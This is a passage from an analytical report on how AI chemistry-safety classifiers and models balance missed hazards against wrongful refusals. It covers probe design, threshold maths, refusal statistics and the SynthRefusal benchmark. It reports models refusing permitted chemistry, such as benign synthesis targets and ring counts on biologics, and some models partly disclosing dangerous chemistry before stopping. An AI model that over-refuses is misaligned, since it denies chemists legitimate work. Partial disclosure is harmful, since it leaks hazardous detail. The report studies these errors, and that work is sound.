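Averaging prevents false alarms from an isolated spike but not from a whole paragraph that scores high. A detailed account of how a poison affects the nervous system could keep the average high for dozens of tokens, even if its purpose is medical. Averaging also delays the response to dangerous text by a few tokens. Anthropic found that windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks succeed.

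A second adjustment deals with openings that could lead anywhere. Imagine two training answers that begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns dangerous and the other doesn't. Because the label applies to the whole answer, ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. Anthropic instead weights the error at each position by

*w*ₜ = exp(*m*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*m*ₛ/τ),

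where the sum covers all positions in the answer and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can rate the shared paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless answer gets a great deal of weight, and training corrects it strongly.

Both adjustments mainly target false positives, but Anthropic reports their benefit as fewer false negatives. It set every version of the probe to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and compared the share of attacks that succeeded. Each adjustment alone lowered that share, and the two together lowered it most, to about 1.4%. As with the harmless list, a classifier that gives harmless text lower scores can use a lower threshold without refusing more of it.

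The probe was nearly as good as a much larger classifier at stopping attacks, but it flagged more benign scientific requests. Using it to select requests for a second check limits the harm to chemists, since most of those mistaken flags never become refusals.

The probe also influences the second check. The finished system sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier and then combines the two logits, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. Suppose the blocking threshold is zero and the probe's logit for a legitimate toxicology question is +3. If the classifier's logit is −3, the combined score is +0.3 and the system blocks the question. The system would allow the question only if the classifier's logit were below about −3.7.

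Anthropic combined the probe with the larger classifier, and the combination stopped more attacks than either did alone. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the larger classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes.

### What each change achieved

The table gives Anthropic's measurements for the four designs, with the cost of the older pair of classifiers set at 100.

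| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last row is based on about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, in which testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. One vulnerability is too few to show that the probe made the system more robust than the previous version. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, which is stronger evidence that the new generation reduced false negatives.

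The final step did worse on false positives, because adding the probe raised the refusal rate from 0.036% to 0.050%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the drop is about a third when the new system is compared with Anthropic's later version of the older design. These systems also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, so a change in the overall rate may not match what chemists experienced.

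### What OpenAI and Google have published

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra keeps GPT-5.6's two-stage monitor, so its first stage checks only the topic of a conversation. Anthropic contrasts this with its own first stage, which looks for attempts to get past the safeguards.

A first stage based on topic should miss few dangerous requests, because recognising that a text is about toxins is easier than recognising that it is harmful. But it also sends a large share of legitimate scientific work to the second stage, which must then make nearly all the distinctions between permitted and prohibited chemistry. The second stage restricts some dual-use help that the model itself might give. OpenAI's examples include improving a method for modifying a toxin and scaling up a restricted process.

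Like Anthropic's probes, OpenAI's activation classifiers use the model's internal state. OpenAI trains them separately for each model because activation patterns differ. A flag only pauses the answer, so a false alarm causes a delay rather than a refusal if the follow-up check corrects it. It is less clear how much this matters in chemistry. The system card describes the technique as part of a design shared by both areas, but elsewhere OpenAI presents its introduction in GPT-5.6 as a measure against cyber abuse.

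OpenAI reported that its monitor for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases in a deliberately difficult test set. It caught 87.7% from the prompt alone and 89.7% from the model's response alone, so checking both helped. The results include no separate figure for chemistry and no false-positive rate for the monitor.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, measured both errors in GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, though in biology rather than chemistry. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so false negatives fell by about half. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%, so false positives rose from 1% to 4.7%. In OpenAI's own biology test, run without those safeguards, the share of benign requests answered also fell, from 98.9% to 97.8%. The rise in false positives in biology contrasts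 with OpenAI's general claim that Astra improved on both errors.

Google's published work gives less detail about chemistry. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information as one of four areas in which future models could pose severe risks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) surveys research in which probes often detected risky conversations earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that process text. These findings support using probes as a low-compute first stage, but they provide little evidence about whether a Gemini probe could distinguish a toxicologist's questions from a poisoner's.

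## How is the blocking threshold set, and what does an average refusal rate hide?

Once a classifier can score requests, the developer has to choose the score at which the system starts blocking. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a developer tests a chemistry filter on 1,000 simulated attacks and 100,000 harmless chemistry conversations, with these invented results:

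| Threshold | Attacks blocked | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 (70%) | 50 (0.05%) |
| 0.7 | 850 (85%) | 300 (0.3%) |
| 0.5 | 950 (95%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| 0.3 | 980 (98%) | 9,000 (9%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 150 more attacks and blocks 250 more harmless conversations. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 stops only 30 more attacks but blocks 7,000 more harmless conversations, because the attacks that still get through at 0.5 look a lot like ordinary chemistry. The developer chooses a row of this table by setting the threshold, but has to train a better classifier to improve the numbers in the rows.

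Language models show a similar trade-off even without a separate filter. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on toxic prompts and on safe prompts that resemble them. The models that refused the most toxic prompts also tended to refuse the most safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. Telling a model to be safe as well as helpful also increased both kinds of refusal, but by amounts that varied between models. One version of GPT-3.5 refused around 35% more of the toxic prompts and 55% more of the safe ones, while a large Mistral model refused around 20% more of the toxic prompts and only 10% more of the safe ones.

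### Detection within a limit on false positives

For its 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers, Anthropic set limits on false positives and then looked for the best detection within them. The system had one threshold for the input classifier and another for the output classifier, so the company tried many combinations of the two. It kept the combination that caught the most simulated attacks while meeting three conditions:

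- on WildChat conversations with several user messages, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate of the unguarded model;
- on WildChat conversations with a single user message, the false-positive rate could be at most 5%;
- on OR-Bench, the classifiers could add at most 5 percentage points.

In the invented table, a limit of 0.5% would lead the developer to choose a threshold of 0.7.

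This procedure doesn't require anyone to estimate how common dangerous requests are or how much harm they do. But it measures detection narrowly, because all the simulated attacks were disguised versions of ten questions about chemical weapons. A high score shows that the classifiers recognise those ten questions in many disguises. They could catch a higher or lower share of real dangerous requests.

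The meaning of a false-positive limit depends just as much on the test data. If the harmless conversations in a test set contain very little chemistry, a classifier can wrongly block many legitimate chemistry requests and still meet the limit.

### How much chemistry is in the test sets?

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered about a million conversations by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. About 41% of the conversations have more than one user message. In a sample of English conversations, 61.9% of opening prompts asked for creative writing or help with writing, and 6.3% asked for factual information. At least one of two automated measures flagged about a tenth of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content, which a chemical-weapons filter should let through.

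Chemistry is a very small part of WildChat. Zhang, Kim and Deng (2025), in *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*, sorted 182,330 WildChat conversations by topic and put 1,339 of them, or 0.7%, under general chemistry and reactions. They had removed near-duplicates, very long conversations and infrequent users, so the share in the full collection may differ somewhat. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, put the combined share of physics and chemistry at 1.4% to 2.0% of WildChat use, depending on how active the users were.

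With chemistry at only 0.7% of conversations, the 0.5-point limit gives chemists little protection. If every added false positive fell on a chemistry conversation, the classifiers could block about two-thirds of the chemistry in the multi-message set and still meet the limit. The 5% limit for single messages would let them block every chemistry question. Anthropic's classifiers did not block chemistry on anything like this scale.

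WildChat also differs from ordinary chatbot use. Hicke and Tomlinson compared it with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat over-represents highly proficient "power" users. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat use and 3.5% of Copilot use. Physics and chemistry made up about 2% of each, so the small amount of chemistry is probably not peculiar to WildChat. Another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, may be more useful for testing chemistry filters. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for mapping such collections by topic, reports a distinct cluster of chemistry conversations there, though a cluster doesn't show how varied the questions are.

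OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts, all written by a language model. Cui and colleagues had the model write harmful requests and rewrite each one as several safe requests that other models might still refuse. Three other models then voted on whether each result was safe. The ten prompt categories include deception, privacy, self-harm and violence, but not chemistry. If a chemical-weapons classifier passes OR-Bench, that shows it can ignore alarming language about other subjects, but not that it can distinguish treating nerve-agent poisoning from making a nerve agent.

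### The published refusal rates

Anthropic has published four main figures for how often its classifiers refuse or flag real traffic:

| System | Rate | What the rate measures | Prohibited subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% | Claude.ai traffic refused | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Improved version | About 1.74% | False positives on Claude.ai traffic | Same rules as the prototype |
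| Chemical-weapons version | 0.38 points | Increase in refusals across 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Chemical weapons only |
| 2026 system | 0.05% | Queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged in a month-long trial | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

The fall from 44% to 1.74% is the cleanest comparison, because both systems used the same rules. A higher threshold alone would have let more attacks through, but when Anthropic replayed a sample of the testers' prompts, fewer attacks succeeded against the improved version than against the prototype. Better training must therefore account for at least part of the gain. The replay somewhat favours the improved version, though, because the testers had designed their attacks against the prototype.

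The next drop, from 1.74% to 0.38%, does not show the same kind of progress, because the chemical-weapons version covered fewer subjects and its figure counts only refusals beyond those the model would have made anyway. That figure also represents only 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and the usual margin of error for such a count runs from about 0.2% to 0.55%.

The 0.05% figure uses yet another denominator, queries, and a conversation can contain several. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, a conversation with 20 queries would have about a 1% chance of at least one flag. The 2026 figure also comes from a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score real traffic without acting on the result, so users had no reason to rephrase a question and try again, as they might after a real refusal.

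For the newer systems, Anthropic also set the threshold differently, replacing the three limits with a single target of a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. The older pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier both met this target, but the older pair refused almost twice as large a share of real traffic. The average refusal rate on WildChat is therefore only a rough guide even to the average rate in use.

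### What the 2025 classifiers did to chemistry questions

Anthropic acknowledged that the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions, and it measured the effect in two ways.

The more realistic test used WildChat. Anthropic used a model to find conversations in which someone asked for chemistry information, kept those classified with at least 99% confidence, and randomly sampled 500 with one user message and 500 with several. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself refused 3.6% of the 1,000, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, so about 7% got no answer. That 3.4% is roughly nine times the 0.38 percentage points the classifiers added on general traffic.

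Some of those 34 additional blocks may have been correct. The model that selected the conversations had instructions to look for chemistry, including questions about buying and transporting chemicals, but had no instructions to check whether the requests were harmless. But dangerous requests are so rare in ordinary traffic that most of the blocks were probably mistakes. With only 1,000 conversations, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way.

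The other test used harmless exam questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. The filter might therefore have blocked about one in four questions from a doctoral student, but a student revising basic chemistry would rarely have noticed it.

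Anthropic attributes the gap to the difficulty of the material, which a small classifier may not be able to understand. In its tests, larger classifiers generally made fewer false positives on both sets when every classifier was set to catch 20% of attacks. A working filter needs to catch far more than that, so the improvement might be smaller at a realistic threshold. Another likely cause is that advanced questions mention more reagents, reaction steps and purification methods, which also appear in requests for help making a weapon.

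The exam results don't show how often working chemists were blocked, because exam questions aren't typical of what people ask a chatbot, but they do suggest that the burden of blocking rises with expertise. A sample of general traffic would barely show this pattern. If chemistry were as common as it is in WildChat, 5,000 conversations would include fewer than 40 about it, and most of those would probably be elementary.

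### A worked example with ten million conversations

Suppose a service handles ten million conversations. Of these, 100,000 are about chemistry, including the only 10 that are dangerous. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations, it produces about 5,000 false flags.

The effect on chemists depends on how many of those flags fall on chemistry conversations. If 4,000 do, the system blocks 4% of harmless chemistry conversations and about 0.01% of everything else, so a harmless chemistry conversation is about 400 times as likely to be blocked. The table shows how this changes with the distribution of flags.

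| False flags on chemistry | Harmless chemistry blocked | Other conversations blocked | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 of 5,000 | 4% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 of 5,000 | 1% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 500 of 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.045% | 0.05% |
| 50 of 5,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The developer could truthfully publish the same average in all four cases. If blocks are independent, a chemist who has 50 conversations a month has about an 87% chance of at least one wrongful block that month in the top row, and about a 2.5% chance in the bottom row.

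The top row may be too pessimistic. If chemistry made up between 0.7% and 2% of Claude.ai traffic, and the 2025 classifiers blocked it at the 3.4% rate found in WildChat, chemistry would account for about 6% to 18% of the 0.38-point increase. The rest would have fallen on conversations that were not plainly about chemistry. One possible reason is that Anthropic also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the subject. This estimate is rough because it combines two sources of traffic, but it suggests a result closer to the middle rows, where chemists would still be blocked ten or twenty times as often as the average implies.

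Precision is poor in every row. At 95% recall, the classifier catches 9.5 of the 10 dangerous conversations on average, and about one in 527 of its flags is correct. That share would rise if a larger proportion of conversations were dangerous, so a developer can't work out the classifier's precision from its refusal rate alone.

To see the effect on chemists, a developer would have to measure a large sample of chemistry conversations separately. A thousand may not be enough, because a false-positive rate of 0.5% would produce about five blocks and a rate of 1% about ten, a difference that could easily be chance. The developer could also add a limit on the false-positive rate for chemistry when choosing the threshold, but the system would then detect less misuse unless the classifier improved.

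### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A precision of 0.2% sounds like a failure, but whether it is one depends on the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *C*_FP the cost of a false positive and *C*_FN the cost of a false negative. Blocking the request does damage only if it was harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*)*C*_FP. Allowing it does damage only if it was harmful, so the expected cost of allowing is *pC*_FN. Blocking is the better choice when

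(1 − *p*)*C*_FP < *pC*_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block only requests that are more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the system should block any request whose probability of harm is above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. It should then block even a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

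By this standard, the filter in the example is worthwhile. Its 5,000 false alarms do 5,000 units of harm, and the 9.5 dangerous conversations it stops would have done 95,000. But the 1,000 flags outside chemistry in the top row stop no dangerous conversations, so a better filter would drop them. The rule applies to each request separately because a filter can be worthwhile on average and still include a group of flags that do only harm.

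The rule can also justify very crude screening. In the example, 10 of the 100,000 chemistry conversations are dangerous, so without a classifier each has a 0.01% probability of being dangerous. That is almost exactly the cut-off, and a developer with no classifier would do about equally well by blocking all chemistry or none of it. A classifier helps by separating the many conversations with a much lower probability from the few with a higher one, which lets the system answer most of them.

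The same reasoning can show how many false alarms a developer implicitly treats as equal to one miss when it limits false positives. If the rates in this section's first table apply to 100,000 chemistry conversations, 10 of them dangerous, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 1.5 more dangerous conversations and adds 250 false alarms, or about 170 per additional catch. That figure rises to 1,700 when the threshold goes from 0.7 to 0.5, and to about 23,000 from 0.5 to 0.3. A developer that stops at 0.7 because of a 0.5% limit is acting as if one miss were as bad as somewhere between 170 and 1,700 false alarms. A developer that believes one miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms should choose 0.5 and accept blocking 2% of harmless chemistry.

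No one knows the true ratio, and developers and chemists may estimate it very differently. Most of the dangerous questions that get through would not cause an attack, because the person may give up, fail or find the same information elsewhere. A miss should therefore be weighted by the harm that the answer adds on average. The harm from a false alarm also varies, from a moment's annoyance for a curious reader to delayed treatment for a poisoned patient.

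### Why the score has to be calibrated

The cost rule works with probabilities, and a classifier's score may not be one. A score is calibrated if, among all requests that score 0.7, about 70% are harmful. Harmful examples are usually far more common in a classifier's training data than in real traffic, so its scores tend to be much too high there.

The correction is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that a request is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless. If the training examples otherwise resemble real traffic, then

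real odds = odds from the score × (odds in real traffic / odds in training data).

Suppose half of the training examples were harmful, so the training odds of harm were 1 to 1. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1. Among real chemistry conversations, where 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the same score means odds of about 99 to 10,000, or a probability of about 1%. Applying the 0.01% cut-off directly to the raw scores would block nearly everything, because few harmless requests would score below it.

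After the correction, a cost ratio of 10,000 gives a score threshold of about 0.5 for chemistry conversations. For traffic as a whole, where 1 conversation in a million is dangerous, the threshold is about 0.99. Only the base rate differs between the two cases. An error in the base rate therefore moves the threshold as much as an error of the same size in the cost ratio.

Anthropic's procedure avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the company doubled every score and every threshold, it would block the same requests. But relying only on order also means the procedure can't show whether the limits it starts from are sensible.

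### A milder response allows a lower threshold

*C*_FP depends on what the system does when it flags a request. Refusing a toxicologist's question is worse than taking an extra second to check it. If a milder response prevents the same harm but has a *C*_FP one hundredth that of a refusal, the cut-off in the example falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million.

Anthropic's 2026 system works this way. Its threshold for a second check is low enough to flag about 110 times as many requests as the system would refuse.

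Milder responses may also prevent less harm. If a response does harm *c* when the request is harmless and prevents harm *h* when it is dangerous, it is better than doing nothing when the probability *p* that the request is dangerous is greater than *c*/(*c* + *h*). A response that does very little harm to legitimate users can pass this test even if it is only partly effective, but a refusal may still be better for requests with high scores.

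The developer can therefore use two thresholds, refusing above the higher one and giving a milder response between the two. In the earlier example of 100,000 chemistry conversations, a miss counts as a loss of 10,000 units and a wrongful refusal as a loss of one. Refusing everything that scores above 0.5 gives a total loss of 7,000 units, from 2,000 wrongful refusals and an average of half a miss. Adding a milder response for scores between 0.3 and 0.5 prevents 90% of the harm in that range, with a loss of 0.01 units per mistake. It affects 7,000 more harmless conversations but adds only 70 units for them, and the total falls to about 4,400. Refusing everything in that range outright would instead raise the total to 11,000.

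## How do models compare when wrongful refusals and missed hazards are scored together?

A refusal rate alone can't rank models, because it doesn't show which requests they refused. Suppose three models each receive 50 harmless chemistry requests and 50 dangerous ones. The first refuses all the dangerous requests and none of the harmless ones, the second does the reverse, and the third refuses half of each. All three have a refusal rate of 50%, but the first makes no mistakes, the second gets every request wrong, and the third gets half of them wrong.

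*MolRGen* (2026), which tests models on designing new molecules, reports that Ether0, a language model specialised in chemistry, refused in about 11% of its attempts at ordinary design tasks. Over repeated attempts, it refused at least once on 983 of 1,000 prompts, which suggests the refusals had little to do with what the prompt said. Because the tasks were all routine, these results measure Ether0's wrongful refusals but not how often it misses hazards.

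### A test with both kinds of molecule

Wang and colleagues, who work at Onepot AI, a company that automates laboratory chemistry, published a test of both errors in August 2026. In SynthRefusal, one of the three parts of onepot-Bench 0, they asked 11 models how to make each of 282 molecules:

- 50 benign molecules;
- 50 substances banned in sport;
- 50 poisons;
- 32 explosives;
- 50 drugs from Schedules I to IV of US drug law, which are separate from the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules;
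- 50 chemical-warfare agents.

The last five groups make up the "controlled" targets. Because notation can affect whether a model refuses, the researchers presented each molecule by common name, CAS registry number and two kinds of structure string. They ran most models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

They then sorted the responses into five outcomes. A model could refuse cleanly, answer, fail to identify the molecule, or confidently answer about the wrong molecule. The fifth outcome, partial disclosure, means the response revealed some relevant chemistry before the model refused or the provider's safety system cut it off. The published refusal rate is the number of clean refusals divided by the total number of clean refusals and answers. Leaving out identification failures makes sense, since failing to recognise a nerve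 agent isn't a sign of caution.

To combine the two errors, Wang and colleagues calculated an alignment index,

*A* = √(*cq*),

where *c* is the share of benign targets the model answers and *q* is its refusal rate on controlled targets, with each category counting equally. A model that refuses everything has *c* = 0 and a model that refuses nothing has *q* = 0, so both get an index of zero. A model that answers 90% of benign requests and refuses 40% of controlled ones gets √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. The ordinary average of those two figures would be 65%. The square root of the product is always lower when the two parts are unequal, so a model can't fully make up for one error by avoiding the other.

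### Two cautious models with different costs

The table gives refusal rates at high reasoning effort, averaged over the four notations.

| Model | Developer | Benign targets refused | Controlled targets refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 96% | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 39% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 7% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 6% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0% | 63% |
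| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0% | 33% |

Muse Spark refused benign and controlled targets at nearly the same rate. Fable 5 did distinguish between them, but its refusal rate was 32 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's on benign targets and 9 points higher on controlled ones. These results predate Anthropic's August change to Fable 5's filter. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing. GPT-Rosalind refused only 16% of controlled targets, as expected of a model that OpenAI offers to selected users with fewer safeguards.

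The published index is calculated differently, using a single notation and averaging over the three effort levels. GPT-5.5 scores about 85% and Fable 5 about 84%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 75%. Muse Spark scores about 23%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash is close to zero.

That near tie at the top disappears when the same formula is applied to the rates in the table, which gives GPT-5.5 about 89% and Fable 5 about 76%. One reason is that Fable 5 refused 39% of benign targets at high effort but 26% at low effort, so averaging over effort levels raises its score. Someone choosing between the two models would do better to compare both error rates at the setting they plan to use.

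### How much should a miss count?

Any single score also contains a judgement about how bad each error is. A more explicit score is the expected loss,

*L* = *w*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *c*),

where *w* compares the total harm at stake in dangerous requests with the total harm at stake in wrongful refusals. In the earlier example of 100,000 chemistry conversations, 10 were dangerous and a miss was 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so the two totals were almost equal and *w* was about 1. If misses were ten times worse than that, *w* would be 10.

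| Model | Loss if *w* = 1 | Loss if *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.22 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 | 3.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 3.66 |
| Fable 5 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Opus 5 | 0.67 | 6.70 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

These losses use the high-effort rates from the previous table. With equal weights, GPT-5.5 is clearly best and Fable 5 is fourth. Fable 5 overtakes GPT-5.5 once *w* passes about 3.6. When *w* is 10, Fable 5 is roughly level with Muse Spark, which refuses nearly everything, and a developer who believed that weight was right would have little reason to answer synthesis questions at all. The ranking therefore depends on the right value of *w*, which nobody knows, and on whether the test's molecules resemble the ones people ask about.

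### Refusals that come too late

The clean-refusal rate leaves out partial disclosures, which are common for some models. At high effort, they made up about 22% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses on controlled targets, 18% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 11% of GPT-5.5's and 2% of Fable 5's.

The share of clean refusals falls when partial disclosures are counted. GPT-5.6 Sol's 63% covers only responses that were either clean refusals or answers. Of all its responses that identified the controlled molecule, only about half were clean refusals. For GPT-5.5 the share falls from 85% to about 75%, and for Fable 5 from 94% to about 91%. Partial disclosures range from general concepts to usable procedures, so not all are dangerous, and a hint about the type of reaction counts the same as a full first step. Still, a score that ignores them gives too much credit to a system that stops only after disclosing part of the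 answer.

Counting partial disclosures also matters for harmless chemistry, because a partial answer may be no use to a chemist. GPT-5.5 refused only 7% of benign targets, but it refused or only partly answered about 17%. For Fable 5, the combined figure was about 42%.

### More reasoning helps some models and not others

Extra reasoning might let a model identify a molecule and judge whether making it would be dangerous, but the results in SynthRefusal were mixed. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased refusals on controlled targets by about 14 points for GPT-5.5 and about 11 for Opus 5. Refusals fell by about seven points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and barely changed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

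A higher refusal rate isn't always an improvement, either. With more effort, Fable 5's refusals rose from 91% to 94% for controlled targets, but from 26% to 39% for benign ones. Even so, the share of benign requests that got a complete answer rose from about 50% to 58%, because partial disclosures fell from 32% to 5% of the benign requests it didn't refuse. Much of the apparent increase in caution was a shift from stopping partway through an answer to refusing at the start.

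### Does GPT-5.5 recognise danger or just known molecules?

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 201 designer drugs from a list on Wikipedia. Most are versions of controlled drugs with slightly altered structures. GPT-5.5's index fell from about 85% to 67%, while Fable 5's fell only from about 84% to 80%.

Both indices use the same benign molecules, so *c* doesn't change and the whole drop must come from *q*. The squared ratio of the two scores, (67/85)², is about 0.62, so GPT-5.5 was only about three-fifths as likely to refuse a designer drug as an established controlled target. The researchers suspect that it reliably refuses molecules that appeared in its training data but doesn't infer the risk of unfamiliar ones from their structure. A substance list that names chemicals one by one also misses unfamiliar ones.

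The effect of notation supports this suspicion. A molecule is equally dangerous in any notation, so a model that judged the chemistry would respond the same way to all four. But refusal rates varied between notations, and the pattern differed across models and types of target.

However, part of GPT-5.5's fall comes from the choice of targets. Three of the eleven classes are enhancement products that US drug law doesn't schedule: nootropics (taken to improve concentration or memory), PDE5 inhibitors (such as Viagra) and certain peptides. The index counts refusing them as correct. At high effort, GPT-5.5 refused none of the peptides, 27% of the PDE5 inhibitors and 37% of the nootropics, while Fable 5 refused all of the peptides and PDE5 inhibitors and 53% of the nootropics.

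Excluding those three classes raises GPT-5.5's average refusal rate on designer drugs at high effort from about 56% to 69% and leaves Fable 5's at about 85%, which removes nearly half the gap between them. GPT-5.5's 69% is still far below its 97% on controlled drugs, though the 97% averages four notations and the designer-drug test used one. The recognition hypothesis probably explains some of this difference, but a proper test would compare familiar and unfamiliar molecules of the same class and similar potency.

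### Refusing to count rings

ChemAbacus, another part of onepot-Bench 0, has 800 questions on basic properties such as ring counts. Fable 5 refused 38 of them at low reasoning effort and 75 at high effort.

Most of these refusals were on questions about biologics, large molecules of the kind found in living things. At high effort, Fable 5 scored 60% on biologics when refusals counted as wrong and 95% when Opus 5 answered the refused questions instead. The test has 160 questions on biologics, so the 35-point difference means that at least about 55 of the 75 refusals were on biologics.

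These refusals look like false positives by almost any standard. The answer follows from the structure in the question, free software can calculate it, and a ring count doesn't help anyone make the molecule. The refusals were also concentrated on biologics, which suggests that safeguards meant for biology caused them. That would fit Anthropic's decision to treat molecular design as a restricted area of biology. A model's alignment index can't reflect these refusals because it covers only requests to make something.

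### What earlier tests could measure

Before SynthRefusal, few chemistry tests scored both wrongful refusals and missed hazards. *ChemSafetyBench*, which Han, Tang and colleagues released in November 2024, came closest. It has more than 30,000 prompts about the properties, uses and synthesis of some 1,700 chemicals. Safe substances, mostly from high-school textbooks, make up 26% of the synthesis targets.

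The safety grading could penalise legitimate chemistry, though. GPT-4o picked out the chemicals named in each answer, received their official hazard classifications and then scored the answer for safety. Its instructions said that detailed reactions involving dangerous compounds were inappropriate even if the answer was helpful. An answer about making a harmless product with a flammable solvent could therefore lose marks, much as a filter based on a list of substances might flag it. The benchmark scored quality separately, so readers could at least see when a safe answer was useless.

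Han and colleagues also found that models up to GPT-4o did little better than guessing on yes-or-no questions about hazards and safe handling. Refusal rates don't measure these errors, but a model that wrongly says a pesticide is safe to touch can hurt someone without refusing anything or helping an attacker.

*Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) tested four models in February 2025 with 512 prompts, 86% of them about controlled substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73%, Grok-2 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 10% and a Mistral model none. The prompts mixed medical and industrial questions with requests about stronger illegal drugs, and the results don't separate refusals of one kind from refusals of the other, so Claude may have been the safest of the four, the most obstructive, or both. Even Grok-2, which was fairly permissive, appears to have wrongly refused a question about the industrial uses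 of steroids that the other three answered.

Other tests contained only harmful prompts. For *SoSBench*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 prompts in each of six sciences from official lists of hazards. For chemistry, they chose substances with the highest ratings for both flammability and instability in a US fire-safety standard, so the prompts are mainly about explosives. They kept only prompts that had drawn harmful answers from at least one of three small models. GPT-5 broke the rules on 12% of the chemistry prompts, GPT-4.1 on 31% and DeepSeek-R1 on 83%.

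Results were worse in pharmacology, where many prompts are about making controlled drugs. GPT-5 failed on 42% of those and GPT-4.1 on 85%. GPT-5.5's high refusal rate on controlled drugs in SynthRefusal suggests that OpenAI has since narrowed this gap, although the two sets of prompts are too different to compare directly.

Jiang and colleagues also found that reasoning had mixed effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure rate in chemistry fell from 31% to 11% when it reasoned first, but Claude Opus 4.1's rose from 13% to 17%. With a larger reasoning budget, violations rose for models that display their reasoning and fell slightly for models that hide it. The graders counted displayed reasoning as part of the response, so a model could work through a dangerous procedure in its reasoning, decline to give it in its answer and still fail. Such failures resemble the partial disclosures in SynthRefusal.

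The July 2025 risk report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* shows how far a refusal rate depends on the prompts. It used two sets of harmful chemistry questions, one from SoSBench and one called HarmfulQA:

| Model | Refused on SoSBench chemistry | Refused on chemistry HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 93.9% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 92.7% |
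| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 4.2% |

The report treats the low HarmfulQA figures as a critical failure of safety training, but they could also mean that many of the questions are less plainly dangerous than their label. The only model it credits with appropriate behaviour, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and may refuse many chemistry questions whether or not they are harmful. Without a matched set of harmless questions, the results can't rule out either possibility. The report's overall chemical safety score makes the results even harder to interpret, because three of its five components are higher when a model knows less chemistry.

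### Matched prompts, as tried in biology

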